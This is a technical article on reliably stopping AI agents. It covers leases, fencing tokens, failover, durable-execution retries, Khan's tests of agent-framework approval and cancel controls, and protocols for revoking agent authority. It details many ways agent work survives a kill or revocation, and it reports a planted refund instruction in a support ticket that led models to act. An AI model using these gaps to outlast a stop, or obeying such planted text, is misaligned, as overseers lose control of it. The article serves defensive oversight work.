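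Short leases need frequent renewals, but these usually add little load. Using data from a 1980s file system, Gray and Cheriton found that a ten-second lease increased server load by less than 5% compared with a lease that never expired. A hundred agents renewing every ten seconds would make ten small requests a second. The greater drawback is that a healthy agent also stops whenever it loses contact for longer than its lease.

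The limit also depends on clocks and on the harness. A slow clock at the agent can keep a lease alive too long, while a fast one only ends it early. A harder problem, described in *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016), is that a program can find its lease valid and then freeze before it acts, for example while its language runtime reclaims memory. Such pauses have lasted minutes, and when the program resumes, it completes the action without checking again. A request can also be delayed after it leaves the program, as in an incident at GitHub where the network held packets for about 90 seconds. A delay of that length would raise the refund agent's limit from 32 seconds to 122. Nobody can guarantee a maximum for *A* on ordinary computers and networks, so the formula gives a true limit only when its assumptions hold.

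### Fencing tokens

In Kleppmann's solution, the receiving service checks each request. The lease service issues a number, called a fencing token, that increases with every new lease. In his example, one program gets token 33 and freezes until its lease expires. A second program gets token 34 and writes to a storage server. When the first program resumes and tries to write with token 33, the server rejects the request because it has already processed one with token 34. The check works even if clocks are wrong or requests are delayed.

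If an operator stops all the refund agents without replacing them, no agent presents token 34, and a stray request with token 33 still succeeds. The stop procedure therefore has to raise the minimum token number at the receiving service directly. Alternatively, Google's lock service, Chubby, has a function for checking whether a lock's number is still valid, which works even if no successor has used a higher one (Krzyzanowski, 2023). If a program holding a lock fails, Chubby also withholds the lock from others, typically for a minute. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reports that single installations served tens of thousands of clients, so the size of an agent fleet should not be an obstacle.

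This is difficult with agents because many of the services they act on belong to other companies. A commercial mail service is unlikely to check the shop's token numbers. The shop could send all its email through its own small program that checks them, and not give the agent access to the mail service's password.

### AWS's advice to keep working

AWS's advice on agents conflicts with using short leases. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* recommends that agents finish tasks they have started if the control plane is briefly unavailable. It lists tight dependence on the control plane as a mistake and rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high. It also recommends that agents send regular heartbeats, signals that they are still running, so that the control plane can reassign the tasks of any agent that stops sending them.

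Advising an agent to finish its task after losing its connection is sensible if it is halfway through three hours of harmless analysis, but riskier if it issues refunds. A missed heartbeat can mean that the agent has crashed or only that its connection has failed. If only the connection has failed, the original agent finishes its task as advised while another agent receives the same task, and the customer may get two refunds. An agent that was misbehaving before the outage also keeps misbehaving, with permission to continue and no way of receiving a stop command.

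A lease can address both concerns by setting a specific time limit for "briefly", which AWS leaves undefined. The shop could give its analysis agents 30-minute leases and its refund agents 30-second ones, or let all agents read and draft without a lease but require one for payments and emails. The control plane should then wait for *L + E + A* before it reassigns a task. If an agent really has crashed, its work sits idle for that whole time, so longer leases mean longer delays.

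### Failover to another region or model

AWS also recommends failover between regions for components that hold saved state. A region is a separate group of data centres, and a company that runs a Kubernetes cluster in each region has a separate desired state for each cluster. Setting the refund agent's replica count to zero in Ireland doesn't change the count in Frankfurt. If the failover software checks only whether the agent responds, it treats a deliberate stop in Ireland the same as an outage, and may start the standby agents in Frankfurt with a recent copy of the saved state.

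The operator should therefore disable failover before stopping the agent, or record the stop somewhere that both regions check before starting anything. Copying that record between regions takes time, so a standby region that starts during the delay could act on an old version. AWS advises regular drills to confirm that failover works, and these could also test whether a deliberately stopped agent stays down in both regions.

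Some companies also send their agents' requests through a gateway, a program that passes each request to one of several AI models and can try another model if the first returns an error. If a provider disables the refund agent's model, the gateway may switch to a competitor's, and the harness continues with the same tools, credentials and record of the task. This might help if the fault was in the first model. If the wrong refund amount came from the agent's instructions, the second model will probably repeat it. To stop the agent at the gateway, the operator has to block all of the agent's requests, whichever model they would go to.

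## Saved progress, queued work and the stop controls of agent frameworks

If the shop removes every copy of the refund agent in every region, the unfinished refund run may still exist as a database record or a queued item, and the next copy that starts can pick it up. Agent frameworks, the programming kits developers use to build agents, have controls for pausing and cancelling a run, but these don't stop every action.

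### How a task outlives its process

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a task's state that a program can resume from. Durable execution goes further by recording each step of a task, so that another process can take over after a crash.

LangGraph, an open-source agent framework from LangChain, represents an agent as a set of steps called nodes and saves checkpoints of each run's state under an identifier called the thread ID. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three settings for when it saves: before each new step starts ("sync"), while the next step runs ("async"), or only when the run ends or pauses for a person ("exit"). Under "exit", killing the process mid-run destroys the run's progress. Under the other two, the run can continue from a recent checkpoint.

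A stopped run doesn't resume on its own. LangChain notes that reusing the run's thread ID isn't enough, because some program has to request that the run resume. An operator who wants the run to stay stopped therefore has to find whatever makes that request, such as a startup script.

Temporal, an open-source platform for durable execution, keeps a fuller record. It splits a program into a workflow, which sets the order of steps, and activities, which do anything that touches the outside world, such as calling a model or sending an email. Processes called workers run both. When the workflow calls for an activity, the worker sends a command to the Temporal server, which records it in a log called the event history and queues the activity. If the worker crashes, another one fetches the history and runs the workflow code again from the beginning. If the history already holds an activity's result,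 the worker uses it instead of repeating the activity. Temporal calls this replay and describes the run as resuming "as if the failure never occurred".

AI companies have adopted the same method. Mistral AI's *Events* describes a workflow product that recovers by replaying a recorded history. Developers can also run LangGraph agents inside Temporal, and Temporal's *LangGraph integration* advises them to keep LangGraph's checkpoints only in memory, since Temporal holds the lasting record. Wiping those checkpoints wouldn't erase the agent's progress.

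### A refund run that survives its worker

In one version of the refund example, the agent runs on Temporal and sends its 3,000 emails itself, in 30 batches of 100. Each batch is one activity and takes 20 seconds. The developer has set a 60-second timeout for each activity and kept Temporal's default retry settings.

1. **At 0 seconds**, Temporal records the start of the run and its input. A worker begins the first batch.
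2. **At 180 seconds**, the history holds the results of nine batches, and 900 customers have the wrong email.
3. **At 190 seconds**, an operator kills the worker halfway through batch ten. The Temporal server has no way of detecting a dead worker directly. According to Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures*, it relies on timeouts.
4. **At 240 seconds**, the time allowed for batch ten runs out. Temporal waits one second and puts the batch back in the queue.
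5. **At 241 seconds**, a new worker, which Kubernetes started to replace the dead one, takes batch ten and sends all 100 emails. Fifty customers get a second copy.
6. **At 261 seconds**, the new worker replays the workflow, finds results for batches one to ten, and goes on to batch eleven.

The run finishes at 661 seconds instead of 600. All the kill achieved was a delay of about a minute and 50 extra emails.

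Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* describes a similar crash in a program that takes pizza orders. This worker crashes while running the workflow code itself, and Temporal reschedules the work after 10 seconds by default.

Temporal advises developers to make activities idempotent, so that running one twice has the same effect as running it once. A mail service, for example, could ignore a second request with the same identifier. That would keep 50 customers from getting a duplicate, but the run would still send mail to everyone else.

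### Retries, queues and schedules

Batch ten ran again because Temporal retries failed activities by default, with no limit on the number of attempts. It waits one second before the first retry, then doubles the wait each time, up to a maximum of 100 seconds. An activity that fails instantly every time will run 42 times in the first hour.

Message queues often work in a similar way. A worker takes a message and acknowledges it once the work is done. If the worker crashes or is killed before acknowledging the message, the queue delivers the unfinished job to another worker.

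Temporal has no default limit on how long an activity may stay in its queue, so if the shop removes all its workers on Friday and starts them again on Monday, they may carry on with Friday's refund run. The server also keeps the timers. The pizza program waits 30 minutes before it bills the customer, and killing the worker during that wait doesn't cancel the bill, because the timer still fires and any available worker can then send the bill.

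freeCodeCamp has a tutorial that combines most of these features in one agent, for jobs such as reading three days of email and drafting replies. The whole agent loop is a single activity with a 30-minute time limit and up to five attempts. If someone kills the worker at minute three, nothing happens for the next 27 minutes, and an operator could easily conclude that the kill had worked. Then Temporal starts the job again from the beginning, although the agent may already have sent messages or filed tickets. If the operator killed the worker early in every attempt, the fifth attempt would start about two hours after the first.

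The tutorial also uses KEDA to start workers whenever a task enters the queue, so a retry can bring back a worker when none is running. An optional schedule field turns any task into a recurring job. Between runs, no agent process exists, so the operator won't find one to kill in the list of running programs and has to end the schedule instead.

In this design, the effect of revoking a credential depends on what the agent uses it for. When a tool call fails, the harness passes the error to the model, which can try something else within a total of 20 turns. An agent that loses only its access to the mail service may therefore keep working with its other tools. But revoking the key it uses to call its model would probably end the job, because the retry settings exclude authentication errors.

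### Cancelling or terminating the recorded task

An operator can make the stop last by closing the task's record, for the same reason that setting a replica count to zero helps. Temporal has two commands for this, cancel and terminate. Temporal's *Cancellation* compares cancelling to the TERM signal, because the workflow code receives a request, can clean up first, and doesn't have to stop. Terminating is like killing a process. The server closes the run at once, schedules no more of its work, and gives the workflow code no chance to respond. The documentation recommends cancelling in most cases, which is sensible for healthy software, but terminating is safer for a misbehaving agent.

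Neither command reliably halts an activity that is already running. An activity can receive a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, and many activities send none. Workers also limit how often they send heartbeats to reduce traffic. If the heartbeat timeout is 30 seconds, a worker sends at most one every 24 seconds, and the refund agent can send 120 emails in that time.

When an operator terminates a workflow, the Temporal server doesn't notify the workers, and any activity they have started carries on, according to a reply in the forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?* If the operator terminates the workflow first and then kills the workers, no activity is left running and Temporal has nothing to retry, but if the operator only kills the workers, Temporal restarts the work.

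Time limits have the same weakness. When an activity exceeds its limit, Temporal records a failure and may schedule another attempt, but the old attempt keeps running on the worker unless something there stops it. In Python and several other languages, Temporal's software cancels the old attempt about five seconds after the limit. The agent in the tutorial retries after two seconds, so if the first attempt is slow but still running, the two could overlap for about three seconds.

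LangGraph's graceful shutdown finishes the current step, including any retries, and then saves a checkpoint to resume from. LangChain recommends triggering it with the TERM signal. This suits a team moving healthy agents to another machine, but a misbehaving agent set up this way will also respond to TERM by finishing its current step, and it may do so within Kubernetes' 30-second grace period. LangChain warns that the shutdown doesn't cancel running tasks and suggests adding a hard time limit.

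### Four guarantees and how Khan tested them

Most agent frameworks also have controls for a run that is still in progress. They can pause before a sensitive action until a person approves it, cancel a run, or end it after a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls hold back the agent's actions, and found that none of six widely used frameworks met all four of the guarantees he derived from them:

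- **Approval:** while a run is waiting for a person's decision, none of its gated actions takes effect. A gated action is one that the operator meant the control to hold back.
- **Rejection:** an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** each action takes effect at most once, even if the run stops and resumes.
- **Cancellation or timeout:** once the program that started the run has received notice of the stop, nothing further from the run takes effect.

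An action "takes effect" once the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery.

No framework formally makes these guarantees. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests pausing the whole run, not just one branch. He leaves it to each framework's maintainers to say whether a gap is a bug or a design choice.

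The framework tests used no AI model. The framework's controls should handle a plan the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and a model would only have added randomness. Khan built small workflows from ordinary functions, in which an "action" added a line to a log, and defined what would count as a failure before running each test. This makes the results easy to repeat. They show that a fault exists but don't measure how often real agents run into it.

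| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Action repeated after resumption | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
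| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | Action finishes before the timeout is reported |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test.

### Actions that run during an approval pause

The approval fault appears when an agent requests two actions in the same step and only one needs approval. Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds, and the agent requests a refund and an email telling the customer about it. The framework pauses the refund but sends the email before the manager has decided. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

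Nobody could react fast enough to prevent this, because in every failing test the second action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision. In a separate demonstration, Khan had the parallel action send a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before his script rejected it.

The email never needed approval, so the framework arguably worked as its developer intended. That defense is reasonable if the email is harmless on its own, but less convincing if the operator thought that pausing the run paused everything in it.

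To find out exactly when the fault occurs, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step and up to three actions. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, and all the branches that are ready run together. The results depended entirely on where the action stood relative to the approval step:

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same round as the approval step | 577 of 577 |
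| Parallel branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval step, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

This gives LangGraph developers a partial fix that needs no new software. They can put any action that must wait for approval after the approval step on the same branch. This is harder when a model picks several tools in one turn and the framework runs them together.

### Repeated and late actions

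Both versions of LangGraph repeated actions after a pause. When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the node, so anything the node did before it requested approval happens again. LangChain documents this behaviour and tells developers to put such actions in separate "tasks", whose saved results LangGraph can reuse. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a LangGraph user complained that code meant to run once would have to move into a separate node. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid this repetition by saving completed work and reusing it when a run resumes.

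Khan also reported a fault in LangGraph's "sync" setting. If the program crashes while saving a checkpoint, the finished step runs again on some machines but not on others. Several other developers reproduced the fault.

Whether cancellation works depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Some tools run on a separate thread, which the framework can't interrupt from outside. In all five Python frameworks, the actions of these tools went through after the cancellation. Other tools regularly hand control back to the framework, and Microsoft's framework, OpenAI's framework and the Python version of LangGraph all stopped those cleanly. JavaScript has no way to interrupt this kind of code, so LangGraph.js let the action through. An operator pressing "cancel" can't tell which kind of tool is running.

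The frameworks differed most on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan used the programming language's timeout, and the action still happened after the deadline. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work was complete. OpenAI's framework doesn't let developers set its time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so they learn about the problem before the agent runs. That is probably the most useful design in the comparison, and other frameworks could copy it.

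### How often agents trigger the approval fault

The approval fault matters only if models request a sensitive action alongside another action. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each. GPT-4o combined the sensitive action with a harmless lookup in 14% of the runs in which it requested the sensitive action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B was 8%, excluding the more than 10% of its runs in which it used invented tool names. A DeepSeek model never combined the two in 975 runs.

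Khan then connected four models to a working LangGraph agent, using three tasks that had often triggered the fault. The sensitive action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The action leaked 100% of the time when a model combined the calls, because Khan built the agent with the approval step and the action on parallel branches in the same round. He says this result was already predictable from the framework tests. How often models combine the calls in ordinary use is uncertain, since the three tasks he tested were chosen for causing trouble.

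Khan found a much lower rate on ordinary tasks. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. None of the 71 turns that included a sensitive action combined it with a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. Claude never requested several sensitive actions together, but GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 turns with a sensitive action. This is arguably worse than combining one with a lookup, since approving or rejecting one action wouldn't hold back the others.

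The rate rises sharply when a job needs two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team. GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs of five such jobs. Attackers can also cause a model to request several actions at once. When Khan planted an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and a Gemini model in none.

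These models are no longer current, and newer ones may combine calls more or less often. The framework results don't depend on the model, but they apply to the mid-2026 releases, and maintainers may have fixed some faults since.

Public bug reports support part of the study. Khan found 13 from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. They describe, among other problems, runs that restarted from the beginning and one that finished after the user had cancelled it. None describes an agent taking an action while a person was deciding whether to approve another. This may be rare, or users may not notice when it happens.

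### Temporal under the same tests

One response to these faults is to move the agent to a durable-execution platform, so Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal. He turned off its automatic retries so that they couldn't cause any of the failures.

Recorded history did prevent repeated actions. When Khan shut down a worker while the workflow was waiting for approval and had a new worker replay the whole history, the earlier action still happened only once. The other three faults remained. An action on a parallel branch went through while the workflow was waiting for approval. Activities that sent no heartbeats acted after cancellation, while one that sent them stopped cleanly. An activity completed its action after exceeding its time limit.

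Khan doesn't accuse Temporal of breaking a promise when other branches keep running while one waits for approval, because its documentation doesn't suggest that they will pause. Teams shouldn't expect a platform built to finish work to also provide a way to stop it.

Temporal avoids repeating an activity only if the server has recorded its completion. In the refund run, batch ten stopped halfway, so the history held no result for it. The batch ran again, and 50 customers got two emails.

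### SoundGate, a gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool acts, it submits the action to the gate, and it proceeds only if the gate releases it. Each submission names the run and has a key that identifies the action, such as "refund" plus an order number. The gate works through these checks in order:

1. If an operator has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
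2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The framework still has its own faults, so a cancelled tool may keep running on its thread, but the gate rejects any email it submits. This resembles the fencing tokens Kleppmann proposed, with the check in a program the shop controls. Other parts of the agent keep working while an action waits, so a slow manager doesn't delay lookups.

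With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the gate blocked every fault Khan had found in the six frameworks. It also worked with Temporal. The connecting code took 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, with no changes to the frameworks.

The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, and at most 3.3, in customer-service tasks that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. These figures come from only 20 writes, all of which the gate allowed. If the gate saves each decision to disk so that the record survives a crash, the typical delay is 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still small compared with the length of the tasks. Checking all 3,000 refund emails separately at 1.1 milliseconds each would add about 3.3 seconds to a ten-minute run.

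The shop would need to check them separately, because the gate releases a batch as one action and cancelling the run afterwards recalls none of it. If the agent generates a new key each time it retries an action, the gate cannot detect the repeat. If two different refunds share a key, the gate rejects the second, which is at least a visible error.

All of this depends on every action passing through the gate. A forgotten tool can act without any check, and finding every tool in a large program is likely to take longer than writing the connecting code. Khan therefore has the operating system block the agent's network traffic to anywhere except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Approved actions still need a route out, such as a program on the gate's side that performs them. Network blocking doesn't cover files or messages between programs on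 the same machine, which need a further filter. Khan built and tested both kinds of restriction on Linux only.

If the gate goes down, the agent can't act until the gate is back up. That is the right default for refunds, though it gives the shop another service to keep running. An approval request that nobody answers would wait forever, so Khan added an optional timer that rejects it.

Khan, an independent researcher and the study's only author, chose the guarantees, wrote the tests, and built and evaluated the gate. He has made the code and logs available for review, and checked the gate's logic with formal methods as well as ordinary tests. Earlier versions had two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. The evidence for the framework faults is stronger than the evidence that the gate would work reliably in a large company's systems, because the tests for the faults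 are small and several of the faults match documented behaviour or other users' reports.

A framework could also build such a check into its own code. Khan prefers an outside program because one gate can cover several frameworks and doesn't depend on their updates. Either way, the check covers only the actions that reach it. If the agent sends a request to another company's agent, the gate can hold or refuse that request, but it can't control what the other agent does once the request is released.

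## Sub-agents and credentials that outlive the agent that created them

Besides handing work to another company's agent, an agent can start its own helpers, called sub-agents, and leave tokens, scheduled jobs and reservations with outside services. All of these carry some of its authority to act on the shop's behalf, and they can keep working after the agent stops.

### How an agent's authority spreads

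Suppose the shop now has the refund agent pay refunds and arrange for couriers to collect faulty goods, as well as send emails. The agent starts a sub-agent to make the payments and gives it a token for the payment service. The refund agent also sends a collection task to the courier company's agent and reserves vans. It then sets up a webhook, an automatic message from one service to another, so that the warehouse system triggers a refund whenever a return arrives. An operator then kills the refund agent.

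| What the agent leaves behind | Why it still works | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment sub-agent | It runs as a separate process | A stop signal of its own, or a deadline |
| Payment token | The payment service still accepts it | Expiry, or a revocation that reaches the payment service |
| Collection task | It runs on the courier's computers | The courier's agent stopping the work |
| Webhook | The warehouse system sends the message | Deleting the webhook |
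| Van reservation | The courier has already accepted it | Releasing it before the van leaves |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the first row as a failure of authorisation, in which a supervising agent ends and the sub-agents it started keep running with nobody overseeing them. This can happen only if the system lets agents start other agents, so an organisation that doesn't need sub-agents can avoid the problem by forbidding them.

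Where a shop does need sub-agents, the usual safeguard is to give each one fewer permissions than its parent. This limits what an orphaned sub-agent can do, but not how long it can keep doing it. Separate identities also help, because if all the sub-agents sign in with the refund agent's password, an operator can cut them all off together but can't stop just one. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent a distinct identity, linked to a named person responsible for it. The operator can then stop agents selectively, but has more identities to find.

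### Cancelling requests and tasks in MCP

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside services. The program that offers the tools is the server, and the agent's harness is the client.

MCP relays a stop quite well for short requests. The July 2026 version of MCP's *Cancellation* page says that a client that made its request over the web cancels it by closing the connection, and that the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Killing the agent closes its connections, so no separate cancellation message is needed. The server should then stop the work, but it may ignore the cancellation if the request "cannot be cancelled". The client can't tell whether the work stopped, because the server shouldn't reply to a cancelled request and the client should ignore any late reply.

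Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for long jobs in which the server returns a task ID and keeps working in the background while the client checks back for the result. A task is designed to survive a client crash, so killing the agent no longer cancels the work. The client has to send a separate cancel request. The server must acknowledge it, but "is not obligated to actually stop the work", and the task may still finish normally.

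The cancel request also needs the task ID. An earlier version of MCP let clients list their tasks. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the current design, removed this feature because many servers can't tell which tasks belong to which caller. On those servers, a list could let one caller cancel another's tasks or read their results. Removing it was a sound security decision, but it complicates emergency stops. If the only copy of the ID was in the memory of the agent that the operator killed, the operator can't cancel the task through MCP. The specification recommends that clients save task IDs so that they can resume after a crash. A shop should keep the saved IDs somewhere the operator can read them.

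An organization could also refuse tasks altogether. The server decides whether a request becomes a task, but only for clients that have declared support for the extension. If the client doesn't declare support, every tool call stays tied to a live connection, and killing the agent at least sends a cancellation. Some tools won't run, though, because a server that can do the work only as a task has to return an error.

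### Cancelling another company's agent in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents, often at different companies, use to give each other tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes operations for listing and cancelling tasks, so an operator who has lost a task's ID may be able to recover it. But Zhu and Wang point out that A2A specifies an attempt to cancel and doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has ended.

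Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for one A2A service, says that if an agent supports cancelling tasks, callers should expect no more updates about a cancelled task. But a lack of updates is weak evidence that the task has stopped, because a task could also keep running without reporting.

A2A is also designed to keep each agent's inner workings private. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, it standardises a description of the agent, the task, the messages and the output. If the courier's agent passes the collection to a subcontractor's agent, the shop can see the status of the task it sent to the courier, but A2A doesn't require the courier to reveal the subcontractor's task. Companies have good reasons to want this privacy, but it means the shop relies on the courier to pass on the cancellation.

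### What revoking a token ends

Revoking credentials is an alternative to asking each agent to stop. OAuth is the most common standard for giving a program limited access to an account. An issuer gives the agent an access token to present to services, and often a refresh token to get new access tokens. OAuth revocation is a request to the issuer to invalidate one particular token. Zhu and Wang list four things that can survive revocation: tokens derived from the revoked one, permissions a service has stored, work a service has already accepted, and actions that never depended on the token.

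Even the revoked token itself may continue to work. Many access tokens are small documents that contain an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The payment service can verify the signature and compare the expiry time with its own clock without contacting the issuer. This offline check is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but the payment service doesn't learn about revocations from it. For example:

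1. At 09:00, the issuer gives the payment sub-agent a token valid for one hour.
2. At 09:10, the operator revokes the token, and the issuer confirms that it is invalid.
3. At 09:11, the sub-agent presents the token. The signature is genuine and 49 minutes remain, so the payment service pays.
4. At 10:00, the token expires and the payment service refuses it.

At one refund every ten seconds, the sub-agent pays 300 refunds after the operator revokes its token. When a service checks tokens offline, a revoked token stays usable for its remaining lifetime plus any error in the service's clock. With five-minute tokens, the sub-agent could pay at most about 30 refunds after revocation, provided the operator also revoked its refresh token. A short-lived token that the agent has to keep renewing is in effect a lease, and the receiving service enforces its expiry.

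The payment service could instead check with the issuer that the token is still valid before every payment. A revocation would then take effect at the next request, but every payment would take slightly longer, and an outage at the issuer would block all payments. For refunds, this tradeoff seems worthwhile.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, explains how sub-agents complicate revocation further. An agent can ask the issuer for a narrower token for each sub-agent, which adds a delay but makes revocation simpler because the issuer handles every grant. Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the agent create the narrower token itself without contacting the issuer. If the user later withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear way to pass that decision down a chain of such tokens, a problem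 the paper calls "largely unsolved".

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a partial remedy. It lets an issuer notify services of a revocation almost immediately, but only if they have adopted the framework. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, because a fast agent can do a lot of harm before even a short-lived token expires. In the example, a limit of 50 refunds would allow 50 instead of 300. Enforcing a limit requires counting each use, and services that accept the same token need to share the count, or the agent can use its full allowance at each.

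Revoking tokens also leaves the agent's registration in place, so the agent may be able to obtain new ones. For a compromised agent, South recommends deleting the identity itself and passing the deletion on to every connected system.

### A worker with two sources of authority

An operator could deal with what the agent leaves behind by shutting down everything it has touched, but this can cause harm when other people depend on the same programs.

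Zhu and Wang also consider a version of their leftover message and reservation case in which two independent authorities support the remote worker. Suppose the shop's payment worker takes orders from both the refund agent and a product recall run by the accounts department. Cancelling the refund agent's task is not enough, because its payment order is still in the worker's queue. Deleting the worker would remove the order but also stop the recall. Keeping the worker without changing its records is unsafe too, since the refund agent's orders might continue under the recall's permission.

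Zhu and Wang therefore retire an authority and not a program. They call each independent grant of authority a root. For every piece of work, the system records which sets of roots would be enough to permit it, and which set it is actually relying on. Let A be the refund agent's root and B the recall's:

- With {A} alone, only the refund agent's authority permits the payment, so the payment can't go ahead once A ends.
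- With {A} or {B}, either is enough, as for a customer whose faulty kettle is also part of the recall. The payment can continue after A ends, but only after a fresh authorisation under B, for the same payment and nothing wider.
- With {A, B}, the payment needs both. Ending A blocks it even though B is still valid.

The fresh authorisation prevents the refund agent's work from surviving just because someone relabels it. B also has to be current, so permission from a previous recall wouldn't be enough.

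### From retiring the authority to a verdict

The aim is quiescence for one root, so that nothing can produce a new effect under A while work under B continues. The protocol in Zhu and Wang has four main stages:

1. Retire the authority. A central ledger marks A's current version as ended and fixes the list of systems and messages that the shutdown must cover. Nobody can issue tokens, start tasks or delegate work under that version any more, but work already under way can still have effects.
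2. Fence each receiving system. The payment service and the courier each begin refusing requests made under the old version. Each service uses its own log to decide whether a request arrived before or after its fence, so their clocks don't have to agree. A payment accepted before the fence stands, and the service must issue a receipt for it.
3. Account for messages in transit. Every handover from one system to another has a unique identifier. It must end in exactly one way: the receiving system accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires.
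4. Combine the reports. Each system signs a statement of what it found, and the checker turns these statements into one of its three verdicts.

The third stage is needed because separate checks can all be correct and still miss a message in transit. For example, the shop's system might report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a payment order for a refund, and the payment service might report an empty inbox just before the order arrives. The checker matches messages individually because, if it only compared totals, one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

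In the fourth stage, the checker first looks for firm evidence of unfinished work. If it finds any, it returns "not quiescent", even if other reports are missing. If it finds none but a report is missing, out of date or contradictory, it returns "indeterminate". It returns "quiescent" only when the evidence is complete and consistent. A majority of services isn't enough, and neither is the agent's own assurance that it has stopped.

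### The debt to distributed termination detection

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem, called distributed termination detection, long before AI agents. The task is to establish that a computation spread over many machines has finished. Finding every process idle isn't enough, because a message in transit could make one active again.

In 1980 Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a way to detect when a computation that starts at one process and spreads through messages has finished. Every message must be acknowledged, but a process delays acknowledging the message that first set it working until it is idle and all the messages it sent have been acknowledged. Suppose the refund agent starts sub-agents 1 and 2, and sub-agent 1 starts sub-agent 3. Sub-agent 1 can't report that it has finished until sub-agent 3 has reported to it. The whole computation is over when the refund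 agent is idle and has received reports from both 1 and 2.

Zhu and Wang take from this tradition the rule that empty queues and idle processes don't prove a computation has finished while a message may be in transit. They need more than termination detection because authority can outlast every process. For example, all the agents may be idle while a payment is still scheduled for Friday. The reverse also happens, as when the payment worker is still handling the recall long after the refund agent's authority has ended.

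Dijkstra and Scholten's method depends on each process acknowledging correctly, but a misbehaving sub-agent could report that it had finished when it hadn't. A fence at the payment service blocks the sub-agent's payments whatever it reports.

### Test results and the limits of certification

Zhu and Wang built a small version of their system and tested it on 17 cases, all of which produced the expected result. Six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. Two more showed that cancellation alone does not stop a late action, and the other four tested how the system handles invalid or repeated requests.

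The fence also stopped late actions after a restart, and it stopped them from a second process that had opened the records before the shutdown and might have acted on its old copy. Work that could rely on a second root moved to it correctly, while work that needed both roots failed when it presented only one. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide an error, even though the digital fingerprints had been recalculated to match.

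All 17 cases ran in the same simulated setup, with no network or outside service, and the researchers chose the cases and the expected outcomes themselves.

The formal proof covers more than the tests but depends on strict assumptions. The list of systems must be complete. If the refund agent had found a second payment service that nobody registered, the certificate would not cover it. Every registered service must also provide a fence and a reliable account of its pending work. If a service offers neither, the verdict stays "indeterminate", possibly permanently, because finished work and a waiting payment can look identical from outside.

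This is a serious obstacle for agents that work across companies, because A2A keeps a remote agent's execution private. The courier could keep its plans and software private, but it would have to offer a fence and receipts, which A2A's cancel operation alone doesn't supply. For now, the protocol may be most useful as a checklist for choosing a supplier.

### Simpler measures and what they miss

Reid and colleagues recommend three simpler measures, and Lu adds a fourth:

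| Measure | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive shutdown | Each agent passes the stop on to its sub-agents | Anything below an agent that has crashed or doesn't pass it on |
| Limited lifespan | Each agent ends at a set time unless somebody stops it sooner | Harm before the deadline, and jobs left with other services |
| Population and resource caps | The platform limits the number of sub-agents and how much they can do | The agents within the cap, which keep running |
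| Records of spawned work | A controller looks up and stops everything an agent started | Work that nobody recorded |

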